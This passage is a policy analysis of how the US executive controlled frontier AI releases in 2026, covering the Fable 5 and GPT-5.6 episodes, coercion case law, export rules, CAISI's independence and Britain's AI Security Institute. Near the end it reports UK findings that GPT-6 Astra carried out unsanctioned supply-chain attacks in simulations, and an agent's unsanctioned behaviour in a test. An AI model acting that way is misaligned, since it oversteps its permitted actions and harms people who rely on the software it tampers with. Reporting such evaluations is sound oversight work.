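There is good evidence that officials controlled timing and access in June and July. Both companies got their full launch only after officials were satisfied. Conner writes that the administration also determines the standards models must meet. The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes nearly the opposite complaint, that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. The essay seems closer to the truth for June. Anthropic got its models back partly by blocking one technique that many other models would have assisted with, which is hard to describe as meeting a standard. The framework officials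 finished in August may contain real standards, but the public can't read it.

Conner writes that OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. The request came less than two weeks after the directive, which is consistent with that. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on this release before Anthropic lost access, so fear can't fully explain its cooperation.

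The evidence on refusal is better, and some of it comes from a defender of the directive. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Whether Anthropic had refused or was still asking what the problem was, the government soon threatened it with prosecution, so neither version suggests that a developer can safely say no. Anthropic had also let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this cooperation didn't protect it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the directive came before the testing process in EO 14409 could have started, so Anthropic had no official procedure to follow.

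It is less certain whether this became normal practice, because there is too little evidence from the autumn to show whether the process was repeated. In June it looked as if it would be. Axios' source explained the request to OpenAI by saying, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," and OpenAI wrote of building "a repeatable process" for later releases. In October, Conner (2026) still used the licensing label in *The Many Open Questions*, but listed which models were covered among the things outsiders don't know.

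The claim about Congress is only partly right. The administration cited no statute when it approached OpenAI, but Lutnick used one against Anthropic that lets his department require licences for exports. In June Anthropic faced an actual licence requirement with legal penalties, so "de facto" is, strictly speaking, the wrong description. It is doubtful whether Congress meant the power to reach this far.

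### The White House's reply

The administration denies that it approves releases. A White House official told Axios that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that EO 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence.

For OpenAI, this is legally correct, since no known legal order stopped the company from launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But it's hard to believe as a description of what happened. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick himself writing on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The administration also has a legal reason to avoid the word "approval", because if officials admitted that OpenAI needed approval, they would have to name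 the law that required it.

Another defence is that the danger was real. Mythos had shown that a model could find serious flaws faster than defenders were used to fixing them, and the source who spoke to Axios said GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability prompted the request to OpenAI. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process Congress has set out in law.

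This is a good argument for intervening, but it doesn't answer the charge that the measures amount to licensing. Governments license medicines because some are dangerous. The danger helps the administration's case only if it makes these measures emergency restrictions, like the closed restaurant. The directive to Anthropic partly fits that description, since it followed a specific report and ended within three weeks. It fits less well because Lutnick recorded a commitment about future releases when he restored access, and because the reported technique exposed nothing that customers couldn't get from other models.

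The request to OpenAI doesn't fit at all, because nobody had reported a dangerous flaw in GPT-5.6's safeguards. Officials acted before the launch because of what the model could do in general, and the limits lasted until they had finished testing, which is how approval before release normally works.

### Persuasion and coercion in court

American courts have a way of telling a request from a threat, which they developed in cases about free speech.

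*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission sent a book wholesaler lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for cooperating, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done about the titles. The wholesaler stopped supplying them. Rhode Island argued that the commission had only given advice, since it had no power to punish anyone. The Supreme Court disagreed, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

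*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights group, alleged that Vullo had offered executives of the insurer Lloyd's to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to stop doing business with it, but they may not use their regulatory power to coerce them. The justices worked through four questions that lower courts ask in such cases, and the answers for the request to OpenAI are mixed.

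| What courts consider | Signs of coercion | Signs of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | One anonymous source says that Washington cautioned OpenAI against releasing without approval | OpenAI and the White House both describe the process as voluntary |
| Power over the company | Lutnick, who discussed the model with Altman, had just imposed export controls on a rival | The two White House offices that made the request can't ban a model themselves |
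| How the company took it | Altman called the result "bad news" | OpenAI was already working with officials on the release |
| Mention of consequences | Officials asked while Anthropic's models were offline | No explicit threat is known |

*OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the warning about approval. If officials did word it that way, the request was close to an order.

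Even without that detail, *Bantam Books* weakens the White House's argument. The Rhode Island commission couldn't punish anyone either, but the Court considered what a sensible wholesaler would have expected to happen. A sensible AI company in late June could have based its expectations on a very recent example.

These two decisions are a good guide to whether OpenAI had a free choice, but it would probably struggle to win a case on them. They forbid officials to suppress speech through pressure, so a court would first have to decide that releasing a model counts as speech, and that question is unsettled. Officials also weren't objecting to any opinion in GPT-5.6's output. Outside free speech, the government often bargains by mentioning powers it could lawfully use, as tax and competition authorities routinely do when they settle cases.

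Anthropic would have had less trouble showing coercion, since Lutnick's letter explicitly threatened penalties. It might also have argued that officials were punishing it for its views, given its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. But it would have needed evidence that the dispute, rather than Amazon's report, prompted the directive.

### Whether using a model is an export

The directive has a more basic legal problem. Under the Export Control Reform Act, an export means sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Someone in Toronto who uses Fable 5 sends a question to a server and receives an answer, but doesn't receive the model's weights.

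The Commerce Department used to take a similar view of cloud computing. In 2009 it advised that renting out computing power over the internet was a service, which the export rules didn't cover. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to people abroad who use controlled technology over a network. Its supporters evidently thought existing law didn't cover such use.

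The government has two reasonable replies. One is that an answer can be controlled technology. If a model writes working code for breaking into networks and sends it to a user abroad, that code has left the country, and existing rules already restrict some hacking software. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but hardly on harmless ones, such as helping a Canadian with a spreadsheet. The other reply is that some of Anthropic's foreign employees may be able to see the weights or the technical details of how the company trains its models. Showing those to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is much closer to the ordinary meaning of releasing technology.

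Even there the directive seems to have gone too far. The export regulations normally treat a permanent resident like a citizen, so an engineer with a green card isn't a "foreign person", but Lutnick's letter covered everyone who wasn't a US citizen.

These objections might have persuaded a judge that the department had exceeded its powers. But courts hesitate to overrule the executive on national security, and Congress has closed the usual legal route for challenging export controls. The government lifted the controls before any court had ruled, so the department can make the same claim about the next model.

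### Who gains from discretion

Most critics of de facto licensing treat AI companies as its victims. A Just Security article predicts that discretion would favour large developers over smaller ones, based on its account of what it calls the "Chokepoint State".

The idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how some states control points in a network that everyone else needs. For example, the United States can cut a foreign bank off from dollar payments, so banks abroad obey American sanctions even where their own law doesn't require it. Just Security argues that Trump's administration organises much of its work around such points, using them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Just Security compares EO 14409 to the administration's offer to give universities favoured access to federal money if they accept its conditions.

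In AI, control would come from deciding who gets early access to the best models. A leading developer that helps officials make that decision can favour its own customers and present itself as the responsible choice, with the government's authority behind it. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start". Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also criticises the restrictions on access as excessive.

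The summer's events support this account's point about personal access. A message from Amazon's chief executive helped take a product away from millions of people. Altman spoke to Lutnick directly, and Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown to do the same. A company unknown to the cabinet would have found such access much harder to get.

The claim that leading developers gain is weaker. Just Security published the article before the directive, and the first company that officials acted against was a leading developer. The theory can still explain this, because it also expects officials to punish enemies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Anthropic as singled out to show what the government can do. But if a favour to a developer counts as a reward and harm to it counts as punishment, almost any outcome would confirm the theory.

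The leading developers also keep asking for fixed rules. Anthropic wants legislation that applies equally to all of them. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would press for mandatory evaluations, and OpenAI publicly objected to the June arrangement. Just Security replies that a mandatory system would entrench the same companies. That may be true, but if fixed rules and discretion both favour them, the theory doesn't explain why they would prefer discretion.

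The restrictions in June fell on the two companies with the strongest models. Developers with weaker models could release what they liked, so smaller developers did not obviously lose. A small developer would be at a disadvantage only once its model was good enough to attract officials' attention.

The account fits customers better than developers. Two security companies that sell the same service might have got GPT-5.6 Sol at different times, one on 26 June and the other on 9 July. Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so a company left off the list could go without it for far longer than two weeks. The first customers' names would be the obvious place to look for favouritism, but when the preview began OpenAI hadn't named any of the roughly 20 customers it had given access to.

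## How independent the government's testers are

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, although his department's tests of the model had raised no significant concerns. The testers could reach their own conclusion, but Lutnick didn't have to follow it. A testing body can therefore be independent in some ways and not in others.

- **Appointment and dismissal.** A director whom the president can fire at any time has a reason to avoid results that the president won't like.
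- **Choice of tests.** Whoever picks the tasks can influence the result before anyone has run a test.
- **Publication.** Outsiders can check a finding only if they can read it.
- **Money.** A tester may hesitate to upset whoever pays for its staff and computers.
- **Use of the result.** An accurate finding protects nobody if the person who decides can ignore it.

It also matters whom the tester is independent of, because a president may want results that support his policy, while AI companies want results that let them release their models. A laboratory that OpenAI paid for might be reluctant to fail an OpenAI model, even if it could defy the president. A unit inside the White House could fail any company's model but would struggle to contradict the president.

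### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Congress had not established the institute in law, so a later commerce secretary could change its name and purpose without its approval. Lutnick did so in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" would no longer limit innovators.

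Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre stayed inside NIST after it was renamed. The centre continued to evaluate what models could do and where they were vulnerable, and FedScoop described its main role as "more or less the same".

We can infer even less about the centre from its 2026 renaming. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, CAISI became CAISSI after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence", and the whole department is updating its communications in the same way.

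NIST's official web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that matter more for its independence. Most concern testing, but the centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help to ensure American dominance of international standards. These two duties can conflict with testing. If CAISI found a serious danger in an American model, a European regulator could cite the finding in support of a strict rule, which CAISI would then have to oppose. The centre's managers therefore have a motive to play down bad news, unlike those of a laboratory that only does testing.

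### Who runs CAISI

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic.

Burns's removal looks more like distrust of Anthropic than a general rule about conflicts of interest, since the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The removal could be defended as protecting the testers' independence from the industry, because Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer and its rivals. But the White House could have let someone else supervise the tests of Anthropic's models, and it accepted industry ties elsewhere, as with the venture capitalist David Sacks. The removal also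 showed that the White House, and not only the Commerce Department, decides who leads the centre.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over. In May he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. When he resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but still hadn't by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported the vacancy. No public account links Fall's departure to a test result.

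Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, has been the centre's acting director since July. He had become director of NIST only weeks earlier and still holds that job, so he has limited time for the centre. The president could dismiss a permanent head too, but that person could work there full time.

### What CAISI needs from the companies

The federal budget funds CAISI, so no developer pays its scientists, but it depends on developers in other ways. It can test unreleased models only because companies have agreed to provide them, and a company that disliked a result could become less helpful with its next model. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic also promised computing power for government research. This would help CAISI, which has a small budget, but CAISI would then rely partly on equipment from a company whose models it judges.

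CAISI's scientists seem to choose their own methods, but other officials decide much of what they study. The centre's official duties include concentrating on "demonstrable risks" and leading unclassified evaluations, while other agencies control the classified benchmark under EO 14409.

### A published evaluation: DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, is a good example of what CAISI published before June 2026. It compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

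Several precautions made the result harder to rig. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that gave the answer it wanted. Two of the nine weren't public, which made it much harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. The testers also reproduced DeepSeek's own published result on a science benchmark to make sure they had set the model up properly.

To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It treats a model as a student with ability θ and a task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance of success is then

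p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

An AI model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and the chance rises towards 100% as its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI reported abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

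CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had matched models only two months old. The gap depended heavily on the test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on CAISI's private software test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%.

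CAISI's finding of an eight-month American lead suits an administration that talks about winning a race, and outsiders can't rerun the private tests. One of the public benchmarks came from OpenAI, whose models were in the comparison, but DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on it, 74% to 72%. CAISI also reported that the Chinese model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. The report gives the score for each test, so readers who distrust the overall figure can weigh the results differently.

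### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that CAISI had been told to pause its public reports. Gizmodo described the instruction as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not object to the National Security Agency's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together. Budd addressed the letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and only sent a copy to Lutnick,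 whose department contains CAISI, so he evidently thought that the White House controlled publication.

Three weeks later CAISI was publishing evaluations again. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint study of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. So the Associated Press exaggerated in November when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

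The list contains no recent report devoted to an American model, but this gap began before the instruction. The last such reports came out under Biden, when the centre was the Safety Institute. The public had seen only a few of the evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026. American models now appear mostly for comparison, sometimes unnamed. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, for example, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

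Government testers have good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of what an unreleased model can attack might help criminals, and developers may share less with testers if they expect the findings to be published. These reasons are much weaker for a model that anyone can already buy. The US government has published findings about the safeguards on Chinese models, but no equivalent report on the American models that most Americans use.

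### Staff who answer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) also repeats a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, he offered to share control around April, before Trump signed EO 14409 and the instruction about publishing was given.

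The Associated Press described a less formal arrangement on 8 November. In its story, carried by ABC News, two former government officials said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, or the planned move may have become this informal arrangement. NIST's website still lists the centre as part of NIST, so it formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but at least some of its senior staff apparently also answer to the White House.

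An informal arrangement is harder to check than an official transfer. If a testing report were changed before it reached the minister, it would be unclear who had the authority to change it. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. This concern involves dependence on both government and industry, because a company with allies in the White House could then influence a test without speaking to the testers.

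### The case for keeping testers close

A testing centre can also be too distant from those in power. To judge whether a model would help a foreign government break into American systems, testers may need to know how those systems are defended and what foreign hackers can already do, and much of that information is classified.

Coordination was a problem in June, when OpenAI had to deal with several offices over a single release. A clearer chain of command would have helped.

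A worrying result also has to reach someone who can act on it. Suppose CAISI discovers, two days before a launch, that a model can break into the control systems of power companies. Its scientists can't delay the launch or order the companies to make repairs. If they work beside the national cyber director, they can get officials to phone the developer and the power companies that afternoon. Supporters of the new arrangement also told the Associated Press that it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

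The Fable 5 directive is probably the best example in favour of government testers working closely with officials, because a CAISI scientist involved in the decision could have told them that weaker models found the same flaws.

But most of these benefits don't require the White House to manage the testers. CAISI could already test in classified settings in May, and its TRAINS Taskforce brought in national security experts from other agencies, according to NIST (2026). A president could require CAISI to report dangerous results to the White House within hours and forbid anyone there to edit them. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board similarly investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions, while a separate regulator decides whether to follow its recommendations.

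### The National Security Agency as standard-setter and judge

Critics worry most about the National Security Agency's role in the classified review under EO 14409. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

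The agency could make such a mistake by setting the threshold too high, or by running a test badly and giving a dangerous model too low a score. Either way, the model might go on sale without the trusted-partner stage, and hospitals and banks wouldn't know they had missed it, because the benchmark and the threshold are secret.

Liu slightly overstates how much power the order gives to one person, since the director shares the work on the benchmark and has to consult other officials. But all of them work for the president, and the order doesn't require any of them to repeat the tests.

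Many regulators both set standards and run tests without much trouble. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars and also crash-tests them. Carmakers can read the standards and the crash data and point out errors. Secrecy at the National Security Agency prevents most of this outside checking. Unlike a car regulator, the agency also has an interest in keeping some flaws unrepaired, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and the unknown flaws a model finds are most useful for spying before anyone fixes them. There is no sign that this interest has influenced a decision, though outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

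#### Federally funded research centres as outside assessors

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which universities, non-profits and other organisations run for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a security engineering centre at MITRE, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

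The laboratories' agreements restrict their work for others, so they don't depend on developers for income and have no stake in how the government classifies a model. They already have secure buildings and experienced staff. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable. If an assessor needed 10 of the government's 30 days with a model, the agencies would have 20 left, unless both worked on it at the same time. More people would also handle an unreleased model, which would make a leak more likely.

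The proposal does much less for independence from the executive branch. The Defense Department would appoint the assessors, and one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. Such a laboratory would probably correct a technical error readily, but it would risk its main source of income if it accused its sponsor of twisting a result. The plan would be stronger if the assessors had to publish an unclassified summary of any disagreement with the agency.

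Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Publishing them would cost far less than a second set of tests and make favouritism in early access easier to spot.

### Whether anyone has bent a finding

Bending a finding means changing a test's conclusion for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Withholding a report leaves the conclusion unchanged, so someone can still publish it later.

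| Evidence that would show a bent finding | What is publicly known about CAISI |
|---|---|
| A draft with a different conclusion, and no new test to explain the change | No such draft has surfaced |
| Benchmarks that officials added or dropped after seeing the scores | CAISI says it chose its DeepSeek V4 benchmarks in advance |
| A clearly different result from another tester with the same model | British results on GLM-5.2 broadly agree with CAISI's |
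| A tester's account of an order to change a result | Former officials have described a new reporting line, but no such order |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on its narrow hacking tasks. This gives CAISI's finding some support, but the two bodies work together and may share blind spots. The two evaluations that Axios mentioned in June found no American lead in hacking, so testers don't all agree about the size of the gap.

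Some of CAISI's findings have been inconvenient for the administration. Opus 4.6 was only four months older than GLM-5.2, which suggests a smaller American lead in hacking than the eight months CAISI had reported for DeepSeek V4's overall ability. CAISI also reportedly praised Fable 5's original safeguards, which undercut the government's reason for restricting the model, so officials probably didn't dictate that conclusion. However, the account of this praise comes from Anthropic, and CAISI hasn't published the tests.

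There is no public evidence that anyone has distorted a CAISI finding, but there is fairly good evidence that officials have withheld some. The lack of known distortion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reports that outsiders can read are about Chinese models, on which the White House and its testers have little reason to disagree. Officials would be more tempted to soften a report on an American model close to launch, and outsiders would find out only if someone leaked the drafts or had the legal power to demand them.

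## Executive influence in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain, the European Union and China also examine advanced AI models. British testing depends on agreements with developers, the EU began by passing a statute, and China's internet regulator decides which chatbots the public may use. A practice found in all of these places probably comes with executive power itself, while one found only in the United States may come from the presidency or from the fact that most of the leading developers are American.

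### Britain's institute and its place in government

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million, and that November turned it into the AI Safety Institute. He didn't need a new law, because ministers can create a research unit inside a department with money Parliament has already approved, and leading developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. The AI minister told Parliament in October that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

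In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. Four months later Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the name of its American counterpart. Neither man needed the legislature's approval, and both bodies continued to test for much the same dangerous abilities.

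It is unclear who now oversees the AI Security Institute. The institute's website still describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But according to *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Verdantix, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department when he took office on 20 July 2026 and gave responsibility for the institute to a new AI Taskforce. The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

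If Verdantix is right, the unit that promotes AI across the British government also oversees the people who test it for dangers. The White House combines the same aims, and Burnham created this arrangement within a week of taking office. The institute's scientists may not have noticed much difference so far, but the aim of promoting growth would now give a minister a reason to soften one of their findings.

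### The Astra evaluation

The institute's report of 1 December 2026, for example, describes how its scientists set three OpenAI models to attack Zero Energy, the mock company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

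Twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the runs are independent and the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*^12, which is below 5% when *p* is under about 0.78. The model can therefore probably beat this particular network at least three times in four.

The result is a weaker guide to what would happen at a real company because the safeguards were disabled, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. However, security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according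 to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The British report names American models that people can already use, while CAISI's recent public reports have mostly been about Chinese ones. Officials can therefore publish this kind of finding without obvious harm, and CAISI's silence about American models looks more like a choice than something the work requires.

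The institute also publishes findings on how models behave when they haven't been asked to attack anything. On 28 September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A benchmark of hacking ability, like the one in EO 14409, wouldn't reveal this tendency. The institute has also published an incident report about an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's own cyber tests.

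### How Washington interrupted British testing

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, which it had never done before (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The likely reason, which emerged on 24 September, was that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

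The official also described this as the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with British officials' attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, unless the Americans had tested the model first.

The White House then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access", including at a gathering the King held for AI developers in Scotland. By then the institute was testing the latest models, among them Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

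In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because that model had been released by 9 September. The institute could still examine any model on public sale, but Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. A statute would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but a company facing a conflicting request from the White House could then stay out of the British market. British hospitals and banks would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

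This episode is the best evidence that some of the US president's influence has little to do with his constitutional powers. His staff stopped a friendly government's testers from seeing new models, apparently just by asking. No British prime minister could do the same to CAISI, because Britain has no developer whose models CAISI badly needs to see.

### The postponed AI bill

Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Its government mentioned legislation in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, but then kept postponing the bill. In early 2025 newspapers reported that ministers didn't want their policy to diverge from Trump's. That June, Kyle postponed the bill again in favour of a broader one that would also deal with copyright.

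By the autumn of 2026 the demands had become much stronger:

- Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.
- More than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported.
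- Campaigners wanted Britain to join a declaration led by Finland, which called for human control of AI and for mandatory measures before release (Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

A prime minister with a majority can usually pass a law, so a lack of power doesn't explain the delay. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described disagreement inside the government about how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. That disagreement partly explains the delay, and dependence on American models probably matters too.

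#### A clause in the cyber bill

While the AI bill was pending, ministers sought AI powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and covers essential services such as energy, water and health. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

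In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) gives a more alarming account, writing that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, order them to run tests and punish those that refuse. A developer might, in Smith's reading, come under the bill merely because a power company used its model. Smith, who objects to regulation that slows British access to new models, also complains that the clause arrived at the last stage for substantial amendments, with about one day for debate.

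The two accounts are compatible. A clause can give ministers wide powers and leave the details to secondary legislation. Ministers write this legislation under an act of Parliament, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject it. If Smith is right about the clause, it would do more than anything in EO 14409 to bring testing under law, while leaving most of the important choices to the executive. At the end of November, Burnham's office was still promising to pass the bill.

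### Burnham's announcements of November 2026

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself in the chair. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

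- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims, without thresholds, inspectors or penalties, and the Cabinet committee can't impose them on a company. It can settle arguments between ministers, who must then publicly support the decision or resign. Burnham chairs the committee, so it will presumably decide as he wants.

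Burnham also asked the institute to publish, that same afternoon, a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. This is the opposite of the instruction that reportedly stopped CAISI's public reports in June, but it depends on a similar power, which a prime minister could presumably also use to keep such a letter private. The institute will also draft international standards for the G20 to discuss. This makes good use of its expertise, but its scientists may find it harder to criticise a compact they helped to write.

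Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order seems sensible because most frontier models come from abroad, and common standards would give developers less reason to keep them out of Britain.

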